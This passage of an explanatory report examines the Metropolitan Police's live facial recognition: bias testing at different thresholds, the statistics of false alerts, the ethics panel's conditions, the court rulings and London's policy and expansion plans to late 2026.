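The evidence at 0.60 is also limited. Only seven volunteers had a false match at the settings that gave the 89% result. Four were Asian, three were Black and none was White, although White volunteers made 45% of the passes. If false matches occurred at random, there would be about a 1.5% chance that none of the seven was White. That figure overstates the evidence of an imbalance, because it comes from picking the most striking comparison after seeing the results. Mansfield's tests found no significant imbalance, but seven people are too few to rule one out. The lower detection rate for Black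 women narrowly missed the usual 0.05 cut-off for significance, with a *p*-value of 0.051.

*Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), the police summary of the test by Science & Technology in Policing, was suitably careful in saying that the groups' results did not differ significantly at certain settings. The Met's 2025 news release said that independent testing showed the tool performing consistently across demographic groups, but did not mention the settings. Comer-Schwartz's letter mentioned the threshold, but the published text says the technology "does lead to" significant bias, almost certainly because a "not" is missing.

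The National Physical Laboratory has since used the same footage to test software from another supplier, Corsight, and its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) found a similar pattern. At a threshold of 55 on Corsight's own scale, differences between groups were not significant. At 50, the false-match rate against 180,000 images was 1.71% for Black volunteers, 0.20% for Asian volunteers and zero for White volunteers. The laboratory judged the software inequitable at 50 with a watchlist of 18,000.

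This suggests that the problem is not limited to the Met's software, but the two tests are not independent, because they used essentially the same volunteers. A few people who happen to look like others can account for many errors. In the still-photograph searches of the earlier test, one person closely resembled five people in the custody photographs.

*Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* reports that a test of a third product, which police use for retrospective searches, also found bias and led to a request for an official inspection.

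### Eight false alerts out of ten

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. Officers did not stop four of the ten, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each and arrested nobody because of a false alert. Big Brother Watch called the 80% figure "disturbing". BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the Met replied that the sample was very small and any imbalances were "not statistically significant", but said it would keep them under review.

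Even ten false alerts can be informative. Suppose that 40% of the people scanned were Black and that false alerts occurred at random. The chance that exactly eight of the ten people were Black would be 45 × 0.4⁸ × 0.6², or 1.06%, and the chance of eight or more would be about 1.2%. The chance of eight or more would be 5.5% if half of the people scanned were Black, and less than 0.01% if a fifth were.

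The Met's claim therefore depends on who walked past the cameras. On a standard two-sided test, eight out of ten is "not significant" only if at least 44% of the people scanned were Black. That share seems high, given that the Met has used LFR in every London borough and most often in Westminster. The Met may have made a different comparison, such as with the ethnic mix of all alerts, but its news release gives neither the comparison nor the ethnic make-up of the crowds.

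The Met's false-alert rate on the street was about one-fiftieth of Mansfield's estimate for a threshold of 0.60, which suggests that the force now uses a higher threshold. But the laboratory test produced no false matches at 0.64, so it could not show whom the rare errors would affect. The ten street alerts are better evidence on that point, and they count against the Met.

Racial bias can come from the makeup of the watchlist as well as from the software. False matches usually involve people who look alike, so the more Black faces a watchlist has, the more likely the system is to mistake a Black passer-by for someone on it. Mansfield suggested that the police might be able to use the volunteers' photographs to test a particular watchlist for this before a deployment.

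The Met has not met the condition that City Hall published, because it has not produced evidence that LFR does not generate racial bias. If the condition covered only unacceptable bias, the Met could reasonably argue that it had passed, since the effect is tiny in absolute terms, at eight people out of more than 3 million faces. The evidence on gender is more reassuring. At a threshold of 0.56, where there were enough errors to compare, the live test falsely matched 16 women and 17 men.

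The choice of sites could create a racial imbalance even if the software made no more mistakes with one group than another. Garbett found that 145 of the 231 deployments in 2025 took place in wards where the White share of the population was below the London average. The Met's policy directs most deployments to areas with high or fast-rising crime. Officers told Garbett that LFR arrests are not counted in those crime rates, so arrests from one deployment should not help justify later ones. To show that its choice of sites is fair, the Met would have to compare those sites with areas of similar crime where it has not used LFR.

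## The conditions on authorisation, operators and guidelines

The panel's other three conditions require that each LFR deployment be authorised as necessary and proportionate, that operators be trained and accountable, and that the Met and MOPAC set strict guidelines in which they weigh the benefits of LFR against its intrusion on the public.

### What the conditions require

Because the authorisation condition applies to each deployment, the Met can't satisfy it by showing that LFR is useful in general. Suppose detectives expect a murder suspect to pass through a station one afternoon. Putting cameras there that afternoon would have a specific purpose, and the detectives could explain why plain-clothes officers were less likely to spot the suspect. Putting cameras there because the station is busy would fail the condition, even if it led to more arrests.

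The Mayor of London's release does not specify who should give the authorisation. The panel wanted the Met's internal governance to supply "sound justifications for every deployment", which leaves the decision with the police. That is a weaker check than a search warrant, which officers have to persuade a magistrate to issue. The ICO's 2019 opinion was firmer about the grounds for using LFR. As Ritchie and colleagues summarise it, LFR should be strictly necessary, so the police could use it to find a known terrorist but not to look indiscriminately for suspects in minor crimes.

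The five conditions set no limit on the length of a watchlist or on the offences that can put someone on it. They restrict both only indirectly, because a list must be proportionate to the purpose of the deployment. An undated *Equality Impact Assessment* by the Metropolitan Police similarly requires each addition to be "intelligence led, necessary and proportionate". It gives the system's capacity as 10,000 images, which is a technical limit rather than a judgement about how many people the police should be looking for.

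Operators need to know how often alerts are wrong and how an alert can affect their own judgement. Ritchie and colleagues cite experiments in which seeing an earlier identification, by software or by another person, biased people's own comparisons of the faces. An officer who checks an alert has always seen the software's identification first. Accountability means that an officer who stops the wrong person can't simply blame the software.

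### How officers treated alerts in the trials

Fussey and Murray published their study of the Met's trials in July 2019, two months after the panel's report. They had watched six trials from the control room and the street, and attended the briefings before and after. The system produced 46 alerts, of which Fussey and Murray could analyse 42. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and tried to stop the people flagged by the other 26, but lost four of them in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 were not the person on the watchlist.

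If all 16 rejected alerts were false, the officers caught just over half of the 30 known false alerts. Excluding the four people lost in the crowd, 79% of stops would have been mistaken if officers had acted on every alert. Checking reduced this to 64%, a small improvement for the step that was supposed to prevent wrongful stops. Fussey and Murray found that officers checked alerts inconsistently and with a "presumption to intervene".

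The researchers also doubted that the trials were legal for reasons other than the Met's vague legal basis. Human rights law requires any intrusion on privacy to be "necessary in a democratic society". They found that the Met had not effectively considered other methods, had no clear criteria for how serious an offence must be to put someone on the watchlist, and had not properly analysed proportionality. On that evidence, the trials would have failed the panel's authorisation condition too. The Met saw a draft but chose not to use its right of reply.

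### Fourteen questions for the next trial

The Met is supposed to consider the panel's framework of 14 questions before it trials any new policing technology. City Hall's announcement did not reproduce the questions, but it gave their themes as engagement, diversity and inclusivity. Questions on these themes could have exposed problems with the Romford trials of early 2019, which took place before the framework existed.

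On engagement, the Met did fairly well at telling people a trial was under way, but much worse at letting them decline. Parikiaki reprinted the Met's account of handing out leaflets, putting up posters and having officers explain the technology to passers-by. In research, someone who avoids the cameras is exercising a right not to take part, but Fussey and Murray point out that a police officer may see the same behaviour as suspicious, and the incident that led to the Romford fine began with a man covering his face.

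Diversity can be read as concerning whom the technology affects. The Met could not have assessed this well, because it did not record the ethnicity or sex of the people it stopped. Inclusivity would then concern whose views shape the trial. The Met's objectives included raising public confidence by "listening and responding to local concerns". It cannot do that by handing out leaflets on the day, because by then officers have already chosen the site and the watchlist.

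The panel had also advised the Met to review two independent technical evaluations before any further trial. Lander (2019), in *New framework sets out conditions for facial recognition deployment*, reported that the Met would conduct both before it used LFR again. In January 2020 the force moved from trials to full operational use. Cressida Dick, then the commissioner, briefed Khan on 16 January about this plan and the Met's work to implement the panel's conditions. The one-sentence note of their discussion (Mayor of London, 2020) doesn't mention the evaluations or whether the force had met the conditions. The National Physical Laboratory did not run its large test for bias until 2022, so the Met was using LFR operationally before it had good evidence on the condition on bias.

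Ritchie and colleagues list three wider recommendations from the panel's report: stronger ethical governance of field trials, a review of public views once LFR was in use, and simpler, stronger regulation of new identification technologies. On the first point, Fussey and Murray found no agreed national standards for such trials and no established body to oversee them, so the Met's evaluation team had to work out policy as well as run the tests.

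There has been plenty of polling since, but a review of public views is only useful if the police might change what they do because of it. Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, reported that most Londoners had concerns about LFR while the Met and the British Transport Police continued with trials at shopping centres and stations.

### Liberty's objection and the Bridges case

Liberty thought the panel was wrong to look for conditions at all. Walawalkar reported that its lawyer Megan Goulding called facial recognition "inherently intrusive" and said it would force people to monitor where they went and with whom. If she is right, better training and paperwork can't fix the problem. The panel shared her concern for liberty but did not conclude that the police should give up LFR.

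The disagreement is about where the harm lies. Conditions can reduce the harm from a wrongful stop, an overlong watchlist or a badly chosen site, but they do much less to ease the discomfort of living in a city where any camera might identify you.

The campaigner Ed Bridges, backed by Liberty, tested part of this argument in court when he challenged South Wales Police's use of LFR. The High Court found that use lawful in September 2019. The Met was relying on a similar legal position when it announced operational use, and Paul Wiles, the government's Biometrics Commissioner, warned that its plans could fall outside the existing legal framework (Thompson, 2020, *MPS warned operational use of LFR could fall outside legal framework*).

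Later in 2020 the Court of Appeal overturned the High Court's decision on the legal framework. As Holgate and Farbey (2026) explain in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the court found that South Wales Police had left too much to individual officers in deciding who could go on a watchlist and where the cameras could go. The force's documents allowed officers to list "other persons where intelligence is required", which the court found too subjective, and contained no criteria for choosing a location. The panel had raised the question of location with the Met in 2018, as MayorWatch's *Met urged to set out legal basis for facial recognition technology* reported.

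But the Court of Appeal agreed with the High Court that scanning Bridges was proportionate. It considered the effect negligible for anyone who was not on the watchlist and whom officers did not stop, partly because the system deleted that person's data almost instantly. It also held that scanning many people did not give this effect more weight.

That reasoning goes against Liberty's position, but it doesn't fully answer Goulding. She was describing a change in public space, which could be serious even if each scan is trivial. But a large enough benefit can still make a collective harm worth accepting. It is hard to see, for example, why a one-day search for a bomber could never be justified under any conditions.

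### The Met's current rules

The Met's present policy took effect on 11 September 2024 and is much more specific than the rules for its trials. It allows LFR for three purposes, which Holgate and Farbey describe in detail:

- to support policing in a crime hotspot, or in a place where missing people are likely to be;
- to protect critical national infrastructure, or a public event where the Met has intelligence of a likely threat to safety;
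- to find a particular person whom specific intelligence places at a location.

An authorising officer must also decide that the deployment is proportionate, and the watchlist, location and public notices must comply with the policy. For a crime hotspot, the officer approves the main types of offence there. The watchlist can then include people the local command unit reasonably suspects of those offences and people the Met suspects of serious crime. The Met must delete the watchlist within 24 hours and, with some exceptions, the camera footage within 31 days.

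To find hotspots, the Met divides London into hexagons with 200-metre sides. It scores each one on the number of crimes over three years, the harm they caused and the number of days they happened on. It then adjusts the score for neighbouring hexagons. A hexagon qualifies if its crime rate, or the rate at which its crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local command unit.

This rule is clear but relative. About a quarter of the hexagons in any command unit will have a top-quarter crime rate, however safe the area is, and crime could halve across London without reducing their number. Hexagons where crime is rising fastest also qualify, and if these were all different from the high-crime ones, nearly half of the hexagons could qualify. The hotspot test is therefore little help in deciding whether LFR is necessary in a particular street, and the authorising officer mostly has to make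 that judgement.

The watchlist rule is also broader than the public prefers. Someone need only be suspected of a recordable offence to be listed for a hotspot offence, and recordable offences include much more than serious crime. In the panel's survey, only 55% of respondents supported using LFR against minor crime.

Under the policy, specially trained "Engagement Officers" check alerts, and the system blurs the faces of passers-by who produce no alert so that staff watching the video can't see them. An incident under the Met's earlier policy shows why training alone may not be enough. On 23 February 2024 the system flagged Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, near London Bridge. It had matched him to his brother, who was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring him. Officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the watchlist but still questioned him, made him prove his identity and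 threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. This looks very like the presumption to intervene that Fussey and Murray had seen five years earlier.

The panel had asked both the Met and MOPAC to develop guidelines, but in April 2026 Comer-Schwartz pointed only to the Met's policy and not to any guidelines of MOPAC's own. She wrote that the decision to use LFR was the Met's alone. MOPAC sits as an observer on the Met's facial recognition board, where it offers support and challenge, and it uses the ethics panel's work to set its oversight priorities.

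### The High Court upholds the policy

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought a case against the Met in May 2024. The Met settled the part about its old policy and paid Thompson. The two claimants continued to challenge the new policy, arguing that it still let officers use LFR in almost any busy part of London.

The court dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the judges found that the policy's rules on purpose, watchlists and locations worked together to prevent arbitrary decisions, and that it did not have the faults of the rules in *Bridges*. The claimants had objected that officers could designate a hotspot from "operational experience". The judges read this as the Met's experience as an organisation, applied alongside crime data, rather than one officer's hunch. They also accepted that many busy places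 do not qualify as hotspots and that some quiet ones do.

The ruling largely resolves Fussey and Murray's doubt about vague rules for the current policy. It does not show that the Met meets the panel's authorisation condition, because Thompson and Carlo did not argue that the policy or any deployment was disproportionate. The judges also refused to admit an expert's analysis of how much of London the hotspot rule covers, because they considered it irrelevant to the legal question. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) likewise concludes that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered.

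### Towards a law

The simpler, stronger regulation that the panel wanted depends on the government. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026, with a response due within 12 weeks. The Home Office's *Options assessment* proposed bringing oversight and regulation into a new body, which could also advise the police. That would be simpler than the arrangement during the trials, when the specialist commissioners had little power over LFR. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, wanted to ensure that it would also be stronger. His *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (2026) called for a "meaningful regulatory regime" that puts principles such as necessity into practice.

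The ethics panel advised MOPAC on its reply to the consultation, according to Comer-Schwartz. MOPAC welcomed the proposed law and regulator, and asked for independent oversight, national standards for testing bias and an agreed "serious harm" threshold for using intrusive tools. Her letter doesn't separate the panel's advice from MOPAC's own views. A serious-harm threshold could be stricter than the Met's current rule for hotspot watchlists, and independent oversight would go beyond the internal governance that the panel asked for in 2019.

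In June 2026, with no law yet in place, the Met announced plans to expand to dozens of fixed cameras in central London by the end of the year. Akiko Hart, Liberty's director, told Foot (2026), in *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*, that it was "deeply concerning" to reach this point before legislation. She asked the Met to pause until there were clear rules, a more modest position than Goulding's outright opposition in 2019.

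### Fixed cameras, crowds and phones

Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, argued that policing "will fail" if it can't use technology to keep pace with criminals, as Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) reported. He expected the central London cameras to scan hundreds of thousands of faces a day. The Croydon pilot scanned about 470,000 in six months.

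Fixed cameras make it harder to say what counts as "each deployment". In Croydon the Met ran 24 separate operations, with staff monitoring the cameras remotely and officers nearby to make stops, so it could authorise each operation on its own grounds. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) describes such cameras as temporarily mounted, but Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reports that the ones planned for Oxford Street in December 2026 are permanent. The authorisation condition can work as before if the Met switches them on only for planned operations. But if they run all day throughout the shopping season, a single approval could cover millions of scans, and it would be hard to name one specific purpose for all of them. The High Court declined to consider permanent cameras because it thought their future consequences too speculative.

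A campaign against knife crime, for which the Home Office announced LFR in Westminster and Croydon, has a clearer purpose. Crow's Nest's *UK police deployed live facial recognition* (2026) summarises the plan, which also includes metal detection. But the purpose would limit the intrusion only if the watchlists concentrated on people suspected of violence or carrying weapons.

The Met used LFR at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025 under its rule for public events. This rule is an improvement on the trials of 2016 and 2017 because the Met must now have intelligence of a likely threat to public safety, and a large crowd alone is no longer enough.

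The same rule could cover a protest, but the possible harm is greater because people may stay away from a lawful demonstration. The policy requires the authorising officer to consider this, and the High Court relied on that safeguard when it ruled for the Met. Police first used LFR at a London protest less than four weeks later, on 16 May 2026. The deployment records that Comer-Schwartz describes show the location, alerts and arrests, but people outside the police can't tell from them whether the officer had good reasons to think the benefit outweighed the deterrent effect. Publishing the reasons, with sensitive intelligence removed, would make the condition much easier to check.

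In November 2026 the Met began a trial of handheld facial recognition with 100 officers. An officer chooses one person to scan instead of pointing a camera at a crowd, so this is not LFR. Big Brother Watch (2026) objected that it allows intrusive scans without consent. The five conditions and the Met's 2024 policy were written for LFR, so neither directly governs the new tool. The panel's 14 questions do apply, since they cover any trial of new police technology. The panel's authorisation condition would also be sensible to adopt, and would require an officer to have a specific reason for each scan.
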